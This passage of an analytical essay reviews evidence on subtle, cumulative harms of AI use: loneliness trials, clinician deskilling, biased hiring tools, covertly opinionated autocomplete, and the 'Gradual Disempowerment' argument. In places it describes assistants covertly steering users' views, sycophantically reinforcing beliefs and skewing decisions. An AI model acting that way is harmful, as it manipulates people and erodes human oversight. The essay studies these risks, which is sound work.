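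In their main example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and contains nothing prohibited. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep endorsing the same account and learn which explanations the person accepts. As a hypothetical illustration, if each conversation multiplied the person's odds on the belief by 1.02, someone who started out 20% sure would be 20.3% sure after one conversation and 64% sure after a hundred.

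In real use, harm may not build up steadily. The same reply may have more influence once a person trusts the assistant, and details someone shared for separate tasks can reveal more together. A later reply can also correct an earlier mistake. Adding up slightly bad replies would therefore give a poor estimate of the total harm, even if raters could recognise each one.

Li, Jiang and Liu give three reasons why such harms are harder to see than a catastrophe or a single dangerous answer. First, the harms are harder to observe. An investigator can copy and examine a dangerous answer, but there is no equally clear record when someone gradually becomes less willing to consider other views. Second, the harms are hard to attribute, because a person who becomes isolated while using an assistant may be isolated because of it, may use it because they are isolated, or both. Third, the harms are hard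 to measure, because someone must choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time. An average can hide harm to one group, while a search through many groups will tend to find some that appear harmed only by chance.

They use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. They warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in a sample of its outputs. Suppose raters read 3,000 randomly chosen replies and object to none. The company can then be 95% confident that raters would object to fewer than about 1 reply in 1,000. Reading 30,000 with no objections would lower that limit to about 1 in 10,000, but it would still cover only replies that raters object to, and the student received none of those. Testing longer conversations doesn't solve the problem either if evaluators label only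 the final answer.

Li, Jiang and Liu say that repetition can strengthen learning, provide useful support and help people pursue their own goals, so their argument doesn't imply that long use is harmful. They also cite studies in which AI companions made people feel less lonely for a while after each use. They require anyone who alleges harm to name an adverse outcome. This answers the objection that a believer in slow harm could dismiss every reassuring study as too short. Once someone has named the outcome and the period, a study can count against the claim.

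*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* is a position paper without new data, so its comparison with social media only suggests hypotheses about AI. Its claim that accumulative harms are neglected has better support, since Silva found that only 1.1% of AI safety papers studied people. Experiments are needed to determine whether these harms are large.

### Two weeks without an assistant

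Researchers can study the effects of long-term AI use by interrupting it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

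Few of these people were seeking companionship from AI. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The table gives the change in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the study | −0.10 | 0.03 |
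| Loneliness two weeks after it | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more of other people. The gap between the groups in daily socialising widened over time. Participants' emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

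Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have put to an AI. For example, they asked family members for recipes. A rater reading an assistant's recipe would have no reason to object to it. If people lose something by asking an assistant instead, it is the conversation with a relative, which no transcript would include.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the effect did not vary with how many minutes a day they used it. We would expect this pattern if the loss had built up over months of use. However, early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and the researchers could not assign when people opened their accounts.

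Zhao and colleagues also asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed. Of the answers, 41.5% described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed result. Many people therefore reported little or no change even though the researchers had asked them directly and the interruption had been abrupt. It is unclear whether the others were right about themselves, because an average effect does not show who changed. The paper gives no matching figures for the one-day group, some of whom might also have reported an improvement.

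The answers are about social contact rather than loneliness itself, and they describe two weeks without AI rather than the months of use before. Like the pilot participant who shut her eyes, these people had two distinct states to compare. Ordinary users can't make that comparison because they never stop using AI.

### How far to trust a small effect

An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation is too small to see in individuals. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had abstained for longer would be less lonely about 53% of the time. An evaluator who knew both people's exact loneliness scores could pick out the one who had abstained for longer no more often than that, which corresponds to a d' of 0.10.

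The effect is also uncertain. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect might be nearly twice the estimate or close to nothing. The researchers tested two outcomes, loneliness and emotional state, without adjusting for multiple comparisons, and emotional state showed no significant change. Doubling the p-value for loneliness to allow for both tests would give 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

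Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more. If the true effect were 0.10, a simple comparison of final scores among the 500 people who finished would detect it only about one time in five. That comparison would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Measuring everyone repeatedly improved the study's odds, but when a study is likely to miss an effect, the estimates that do reach significance tend to be too large.

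Dropout was uneven too, with 86% of the two-week group completing the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, abstaining would look better than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got estimates of similar size and direction, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break from AI to help may have answered accordingly.

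Against these doubts, several social outcomes moved in the same direction, and the effect on loneliness was still present two weeks later. But the two-week group reported still using AI less than the others, so their lower loneliness might be a lasting effect of the break or an effect of continued lighter use. Activity records from those who shared them showed no significant difference in use.

Multiplying the result by 26 would not be a sound way to estimate the effect of a year, because nothing in the trial suggests that the effect keeps adding up at the same rate. It would give 2.6 standard deviations, enough to turn a typical person into one of the loneliest 1% of the population. However, a small average effect is compatible with AI use seriously harming a minority. The average would be the same whether abstaining reduced everyone's loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation or reduced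 it by a whole standard deviation in one person in ten and not at all in the rest.

### When everyone in the trial has a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, for nine combinations in all. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. They detected no significant effect of any assigned condition, which could easily be read as contrary evidence.

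Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so a harm that all nine versions caused equally would have left no difference between the groups, as with the student's two rival assistants. The first version of the paper reported that participants were less lonely on average at the end, but without a group that used no chatbot, nobody can say whether they would have become less lonely anyway.

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever experimental condition they were in. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, as Li, Jiang and Liu point out, so this may not be a dose effect. The analysis adjusted for each person's starting score, but someone whose life took a bad turn in the second week may have both become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more. Participants also averaged only about five minutes of use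 a day, and the heaviest user spent less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

Each participant described their own state, and the researchers compared the scores over time, so they could detect a change even if the participant had not noticed it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report led by Jason Phang of OpenAI, lists the published questionnaires used to measure the four outcomes. These questionnaires avoid the problem of the shifting baseline if people use the scale in the same way throughout. They do not show whether the participants would have noticed any change.

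Four weeks is also short for a harm that may take months to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with artificial characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently through reduced contact with people. But only 439 users (37%) answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for dropout depends on assumptions about why the others left. The researchers also did not assign anyone to use a companion, so loneliness may have led to companionship as well as the reverse. The randomised studies lasted only weeks, so the claim of a slow, lasting harm has no direct experimental support.

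### Attachment, addiction and weaker harms

In public discussion, people often describe the worry in stronger terms, as attachment or addiction to AI. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review in which a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies. The team concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

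In attachment theory, a person stays close to the attachment figure, turns to it for comfort in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore, and suffers when separated from it. Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real harm. Liking a chatbot, or relying on it for reassurance, meets neither definition. In one of the 12 studies, of students who used the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. These figures don't show whether the app relieves loneliness, prolongs it or simply attracts lonely people.

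The review also has weaknesses. It interprets studies without pooling their results, two of the 12 had not been peer reviewed, and the team had to reconstruct its selection of studies after losing the original search records. The review covers work only up to 2025. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes later research, led by Karen Shen of the University of British Columbia, that found addictive patterns of use which affect some people's daily lives. The disagreement is partly about whether such patterns justify the clinical term.

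A gradual harm may meet neither standard. Zhao and colleagues' participants, most of whom used ChatGPT for work, went two weeks without it, and on average their emotional state did not change significantly. This gives little sign of withdrawal, though the study admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent. Using ChatGPT may still have made the participants a little lonelier. An evaluator who looked only for signs of addiction would miss any such loneliness in nearly all of them.

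### When the evaluator's own skill declines

Some gradual harms weaken the abilities people need to notice them. A student who no longer writes alone may get worse at judging the essays the assistant writes for her, and an overseer who lets an AI do the checking may get worse at checking. The experiment with heart sounds was too short to reveal such a loss, because each participant judged only 40 recordings.

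The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. Doctors then did some examinations with the tool and others without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with those from the three months after.

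The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The difference of six percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009) and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a commentary published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London cited the result as a reason to be cautious about adopting such tools quickly.

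None of these doctors could easily have detected the decline in their own work. Each did about 34 unaided examinations in the later period. A doctor would have found adenomas in about 9.7 of those patients at the old rate and about 7.6 at the new one, but chance alone commonly moves such a count by 2.6 in either direction. Doctors also get no signal when they miss an adenoma, so the decline became visible only when the researchers pooled the records.

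The study was observational, and the detection rate could have fallen without a loss of skill, because it depends on both how many patients have adenomas and how many of those patients the doctor identifies. If 40% of patients had adenomas in the earlier period, doctors found them in 71% of those patients. The later rate could mean that doctors found adenomas in only 56% of affected patients, or that they still found them in 71% but the share of patients with adenomas had fallen to about 32%. Adjusting for age and sex makes such a large fall in that share less likely but cannot rule out other differences between the patients.

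Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that a heavier workload may have tired the doctors and lowered detection. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Osmani also doubted that such experienced clinicians would lose a skill within three months. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had the tool. So something other than lost skill, such as workload or a change in the patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

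Even if the tool was responsible, the doctors might have kept their skill but grown used to a machine that marks suspicious spots, and so searched less actively on the days without it. A reminder or a few weeks of unaided work might reverse that, whereas a loss of skill would call for retraining. A trial would show whether the tool lowers unaided detection if it randomly assigned doctors to have the tool or not and tested both groups on the same recorded examinations before and after. Testing them again after a period without the tool would show how quickly they recover.

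## Harms spread thinly across many people

The fall in adenoma detection became visible only in the doctors' pooled records. Diffuse harms are also visible only in aggregate, even if they don't get worse over time. A reviewer who checks cases one by one may never find a decision that looks wrong.

### How defensible decisions add up to a skewed result

Suppose a company's screening tool scores job applicants out of 100 and shortlists everyone above a fixed mark. Two groups of applicants are equally qualified, and their fair scores would follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The tool shortlists 10% of the first group. If it takes 1.2 points off every score in the second group, it shortlists only 8% of that group.

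An overseer who reads one of these files can't tell whether it deserved a 62 or a 63, and could easily justify either. Of every 10,000 applicants in the second group, the tool rejects 9,200, and 200 of those would have passed without the deduction. Someone who knew about the deduction could find all 200 just below the passing score, but the files contain no record of it. An overseer who picked a rejection at random and called it unjust would be correct about once in 46 attempts.

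Keeping a tally can help the overseer detect the gap, but only slowly. If she reads 50 files a day, 25 from each group, the tool will have shortlisted an average of 2.5 people from the first group and 2 from the second. On about half the days, the second group will have at least as many people shortlisted as the first. To have an 80% chance of showing the gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs about 3,200 files from each group, which would take about 128 working days.

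That figure assumes that somebody has recorded which group each applicant belongs to. If the overseer has to guess from names and is right 80% of the time, the apparent gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, and she needs about 360 working days. She needs about as long if the records are complete but only one applicant in ten belongs to the second group. Even after detecting the gap, she might not know how to interpret it. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's, and 8% against 10% just meets it.

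The company could find the deduction much faster by experimenting on the tool. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that investigators can test how an algorithm's decision would have differed if one feature of the applicant had changed, but cannot meaningfully ask a human manager the same question. In the example, switching only the recorded group would change the outcome for 2% of files, always in the same direction. Running about 400 files twice would give an 80% chance of exposing this. But an overseer who has only case files lacks the algorithm and its training data, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that such tests depend on rules requiring companies to store both and open them to examination.

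Switching the recorded group would also miss a tool that uses other details as stand-ins for group membership. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) describes a lending algorithm that ignores race but turns people down for having attended a particular high school. In another example, a bank predicts defaults from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint bank accounts they hold, each of which seems to explain half of the differences in risk. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both lose all their predictive power, because they were only stand-ins for divorce. A reviewer of one refused loan would see two neutral-looking reasons, and only an analysis of many loans could reveal their link to divorce.

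### One table or ten pieces

A reviewer who has all the figures may still miss the pattern if they arrive a piece at a time. The psychologist Faye Crosby and colleagues reported experiments on this in 1986, and Cordova (1992), in *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action*, again compared aggregate data with data presented in sequence. Gilbert describes the method in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*. Students read about an imaginary company that discriminated against women in all ten of its departments. Half saw everyone's sex, performance and salary in one large table, and the other half saw the same data one department at a time. Those who saw the table were much more likely to notice the discrimination, though Gilbert does not give the size of the difference.

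This may be because a student who explains away each department before turning to the next never considers how unlikely the overall pattern is. If each department had one man and one equally qualified woman, and chance decided who earned more, the woman would earn less in any given department half the time, but in all ten departments only about once in 1,000 companies.

*Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, a 1994 follow-up, again used ten departments but varied the kind of unfairness. People easily detected cases in which the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. They found it harder when the better-qualified sex earned more, but by too much or too little for the difference in qualifications. These results suggest that people can miss a skew when the ranking is correct. A deduction of 1.2 points would be hard to notice, because it seldom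 puts a weak candidate above a strong one.

These experiments used invented pay data. Nobody seems to have tested the same idea directly on an algorithm's decisions, by showing them one at a time to one group of reviewers and in a table to another. The nearest recent evidence comes from Jakob and colleagues, whose participants reviewed a panel's 256 pay decisions one at a time. The panel had denied a raise to half of the women who deserved one and granted a raise to half of the men who did not, but had made no errors in the opposite direction. Afterwards, participants rated how often each kind of error had occurred on a scale from 0 to 6. On average, they gave about 3.6 to the errors that had occurred and about 2.3 to those that never had, so they had noticed the direction of the bias.

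In another version, the panel assigned trainees to one of two equally respected departments, and it misplaced men and women in opposite directions just as often. These 240 participants were better at spotting individual errors, with a d' of 2.18 against about 1.7 for the pay decisions. But they gave almost identical ratings, about 2.9, to errors that had occurred and errors that never had. Jakob and colleagues suggest that familiar stereotypes direct people's attention to particular patterns and help them learn the ones that exist. Participants in this version were looking for mistaken placements rather than gender bias, and nobody lost pay, so they had less reason to keep count. Still, after reviewing 256 cases with considerable skill, they showed almost no awareness of a pattern far stronger than a gap of 10% against 8%. An AI system may well disadvantage people based on features that no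 stereotype covers, such as the format of their CV.

### What the people affected can see

Applicants and employees are less able than reviewers to detect these harms, because each sees only one case. Gilbert describes 1980s research by Crosby on 182 men and 163 women of similar age, training and occupational level. The women earned significantly less on average, and most of them considered sex discrimination a serious social problem, but only 13 of the women felt that it affected both them and women generally. Any one of the others could have been right about her own case, but discrimination could hardly have spared them all.

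Brake, in *Perceiving Subtle Sexism*, reviews several reasons why women may not recognize discrimination. Some are motives, such as the wish to believe that the world is fair or a reluctance to blame a particular colleague. Another is that women tend to compare their pay with other women's and with their own previous pay, so if discrimination has lowered both, a low salary looks normal. In one experiment, women who set their own pay for a task paid themselves 61% as much as men did. The law has not always allowed for this difficulty. In 2007, as Brake recounts, the US Supreme Court held that the 180 days a worker had to complain of unequal pay began with the original discriminatory decision, even if the lower pay continued long afterwards. Congress changed the rule two years later.

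Complaints are a poor measure of harm spread thinly across many people. An applicant rejected by an AI screening tool would have to learn how it had treated thousands of other applicants before suspecting a problem, and few would think to ask.

### When the total misleads

Aggregate figures can also raise false alarms. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel and colleagues examined the figures by department and found no general disadvantage to women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

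Suppose a company has two departments. The first hires 50% of male applicants and 55% of female applicants, and the second hires 10% and 12%. 80% of the men apply to the first department, 80% of the women apply to the second, and the rest apply to the other one. Women are hired at a higher rate in both departments, but the company as a whole hires 42% of the men and about 21% of the women. An analyst with only the totals would conclude that the company discriminates against women, while a reviewer in either department would conclude that it discriminates against men.

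An evaluator who looks at totals instead of single cases can see a skew, but explaining it is harder. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a gap in outcomes as the start of an inquiry. The gap might come from the rule the algorithm applies, the goal its designers chose, the data they gave it, or real differences between the groups that arose earlier, for example in their schools. Someone has to separate these causes before calling the gap discrimination. Someone also has to decide whether the employer should correct a difference that began in unequal schools.

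### Reviewers who pass the skew on

Companies often rely on a human reviewer to correct a biased tool. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard by having 528 people in the United States choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Earlier raters had judged the qualified candidates' work histories similar in quality.

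Participants first chose without help and then completed three scenarios with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers set the moderate level of bias by running real language models on CVs. Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one racial group by two to one. The table shows how often participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, based on 1,526 scenarios covering both high- and low-status jobs.

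| Recommendation | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

People's choices matched a moderately biased AI's recommendations almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, and departed a little from those of a severely biased AI. Even participants who said the recommendations were of poor quality followed them to some extent. For high-status jobs, severe bias towards non-white candidates made these participants about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates.

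Kyra Wilson, the lead researcher, said that "[u]nless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," HR Dive reports. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because each participant saw only one scenario at each level of bias and so had no chance to learn that the moderately biased AI consistently favored one group. The qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI's advice did not harm the employer in any single case. A participant who used the advice to break a tie made a defensible choice each time, but the choices of hundreds of such participants reproduced the bias. Most participants were not professional recruiters, who might resist the advice more, or might resist it less if they had more files to read.

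An earlier audit of three language models revealed the bias by comparing a large number of rankings. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and never favoured Black male-associated names over white male ones. The participants in the experiment each saw four shortlists, which were too few to establish this pattern.

### Whether warnings about bias help

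If reviewers can't see the pattern, a company might show it to them. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people, half of them Black and half white, to decide whether to grant parole. The cases came from US court records, which the researchers had rebalanced so that criminal histories no longer varied with sex or ethnicity. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The recommendations favoured no group, and a random-number generator produced the charts.

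Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. The researchers measured fairness by the gap between each person's accuracy on men and on women, and between their accuracy on Black and on white candidates, regardless of which group was judged more accurately. These gaps fell sharply, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer than unaided ones. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger gaps on average when each percentage is based on fewer decisions. The last column shows the average gap that a completely unbiased person with 60% accuracy would produce by chance.

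| Condition | Decisions | Gap by sex | Gap by ethnicity | Gap from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 24 points | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

Luck alone would produce gaps at least as large as those in the study, and about the same decline. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect from the differing numbers of questions, but that is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. The result gives little reason to think that the charts reduced bias, or that the participants were biased to begin with. It would be easy to repeat the study with 32 decisions in every condition.

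Outside this experiment, too, if a company scores each overseer's fairness on a few dozen cases, the scores will mostly reflect luck, and overseers who handle the most cases will tend to look the fairest.

### What doctors could see of Vioxx

Medicine has long dealt with harms that no doctor can detect alone. Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, relieved arthritis pain and was easier on the stomach than older drugs, but it also raised the risk of heart attack. Heart attacks were already common among the people who took it, so a doctor whose 65-year-old patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug.

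The first strong sign came from a trial that Claire Bombardier and colleagues published in 2000. Among 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, 0.4% of those who took rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so it could not rule this out or show whether rofecoxib itself raised the risk.

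A later trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent new adenomas did include a placebo. Robert Bresalier and colleagues reported 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among 1,287 people on the drug, and 26 among 1,299 on placebo. Allowing for how long each person took part, the rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 people per year. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004. David Graham and colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

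At those rates, a single doctor would have had little evidence of the harm. With 50 such patients on the drug for a year, a doctor would expect 0.75 of these events, compared with 0.39 if the drug were harmless. The chance of seeing none would be 47% in the first case and 68% in the second. Each arm of the trial included as much patient follow-up as about 60 of these doctors would accumulate in a year, and random assignment meant the two groups differed only by chance in their other risks.

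The trials detected the harm because they counted a well-defined event in people who took the drug and people who did not. Most uses of AI assistants meet neither condition. Medical records include heart attacks whatever their cause, but no one routinely records a slightly worse decision or a lapsed friendship. A developer's A/B test, like Bombardier's trial, compares two products that might share a fault.

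### Harm to institutions with no identifiable victim

Vioxx harmed individual patients, and a perfect count would record whether the drug had damaged each one's heart. Some predicted harms from AI are instead societal in the sense described earlier, and would affect institutions before any particular person. The fullest account of such harms is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. The argument runs roughly as follows.

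1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. This need gives people influence beyond their votes and purchases. They can strike, resign, emigrate or refuse an order.
3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work and judgement in one role after another. Competition presses firms and states to adopt it, because those that hold back fall behind.
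4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to them, and they increasingly pursue whatever else keeps them going, such as growth or security.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Economic power shapes laws and culture, for example, so people who have lost influence over the economy find it harder to win it back through politics.
6. Eventually the loss becomes impossible to reverse in practice.

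The steps at which someone could object are all ordinary and often beneficial. A tax office that replaces 40 clerks with software may give citizens faster and more accurate answers. An overseer who reviewed that decision would approve it, as would overseers who reviewed each of the next thousand decisions like it.

Critics can fairly question whether people need to be economically useful to have political influence. Pensioners and young children do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on both, and pensioners vote in large numbers. Rights and property can also protect people who have no bargaining power. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that there has not yet been a society in which almost nobody's work is needed.

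Oil states are relevant here because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many are autocratic, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause autocracy. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, which suggests that whether step 4 holds depends heavily on the institutions a country starts with.

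A further objection is that if AI reliably does what its users want, people could use it to follow legislation, organise, and defend their interests, much as shareholders control a firm without working in it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because an AI that faithfully serves a company will pursue the company's interests, and competition between faithful AIs can still produce a result that nobody wanted. The main question is whether people could coordinate to change the rules of that competition while they still had the influence to do so, which neither side can settle by examining AI systems alone.

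The argument's distinctive prediction is that institutions become less responsive to people as they come to depend less on them. To test this, an evaluator would need a record of what the public wanted on many contested decisions, what governments then did, and how far each government had replaced human staff with AI. The argument would gain support if responsiveness fell most where the replacement had gone furthest, and had not been falling there beforehand. If responsiveness held steady for years in places that needed few human officials or taxpayers, step 4 would look wrong. Growing use of AI would not test the argument, since both sides expect it. A falling share of national income going to wages would be evidence for step 3, but not for or against step 4.

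Such a study is possible but would need a lot of data. Suppose governments normally follow majority opinion on 60% of contested decisions, and heavy use of AI lowers this to 55%. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 1,500 decisions from governments that use AI heavily and as many from governments that use it lightly. If each government made 30 well-measured decisions a year, the study would have to follow ten governments of each kind for five years. In practice it would take longer, because decisions by the same government are not independent. If every government adopted AI at the same pace, there would be no light users for comparison.

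No one could confirm step 6 directly until it was too late to act. An evaluator could instead test early, and on a small scale, whether the use of AI can be reversed. For instance, an agency could run without its AI for a week, or the evaluator could record whether any institution that gave up an AI system managed to restore the human arrangement it had replaced. Repeated failures would not prove the whole argument, but they would show that a loss of human control was becoming harder to undo.

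One weakness of the measure of responsiveness is that it treats public opinion as independent of existing policy. If people form their opinions with the help of AI systems that lean towards existing policy, opinion and policy will agree more often, and the evaluator will record an improvement even though people's influence on government has declined.

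## Influence that people do not notice

People who form opinions with the help of an AI system that leans one way may come to lean the same way without noticing. Most experiments on this have used autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a writer's sentence.

### Three separate failures

Suppose a resident writes to her council about a proposed bypass, using an assistant that mostly suggests arguments in favour. She may not notice that the suggestions are one-sided, or that she likes the bypass more than she did an hour ago. Or she may notice both but not connect them, because she believes she thought the matter through herself. An experimenter would need a separate question to test for each of these three failures.

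| What she may miss | Question to ask her | What to check her answer against |
|---|---|---|
| The bias in what she saw | Were the suggestions balanced? | The suggestions, as rated by independent judges |
| The change in her view | What did you think before you started? | Her answer to the same question, recorded beforehand |
| The link between the two | Did the assistant affect what you think? | The views of similar people who wrote without it |

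The third answer is the hardest to check. Records can show what the resident thought before and after, but not what she would think now if she had written alone. An experiment with a randomised control group can estimate that only as an average, so it can establish that an assistant changed some people's views, but not whose.

### Opinions that move with the suggestions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, secretly instructed to argue for one side, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The favourable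 assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. It reports two experiments on 2,582 people, both preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed in advance. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without the assistant. The survey of their attitudes included unrelated questions to hide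 its purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written unaided.

The assistant also shifted people's attitudes more than the list did, so its arguments alone don't explain the whole effect. The cause of the rest is unclear, because people saw the list once, before writing, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. Because these people chose to reject the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group to begin with. But in the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing probably started further from the assistant's position, which makes their shift more convincing evidence that it influenced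 them.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. Its users moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group did not.

### Who noticed, and who was wrong

Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the 2023 study, 10% of participants who probably already shared the assistant's opinion called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably didn't. People seem to notice a slant more readily when it goes against their views, which would make it harder for them to detect sycophancy, where the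 assistant slants towards whatever its user thinks.

The 10% and 30% are the shares of people who recognized that a biased assistant was unbalanced. Because every assistant in the 2023 study was biased, we can't tell how many people would have said the same of a balanced one. Some might have, because even a balanced assistant would sometimes contradict them. The question's wording is also a problem, since a writer may find one-sided suggestions reasonable.

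The best evidence for the second failure comes from a question that Jakesch and colleagues included for another purpose. At the end of the study, they asked participants what they had thought about social media before taking part. The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have matched on average, but the assistants also shifted the answers to this question by 0.14 standard deviations. If people's memories moved in the same direction as their opinions, as seems likely, comparing the two would have underestimated the change. The later experiment avoided this problem by recording opinions in advance.

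About 34% of the 2023 participants who shared the assistant's opinion, and 20% of those who didn't, said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking. Most participants in the later experiments also denied any influence. Many of the people who denied being influenced may have been right. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who approved of social media by ten percentage points, which it could have done by changing 10 answers in every 100, and more people than that said they had been influenced.

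### How long the shift lasts

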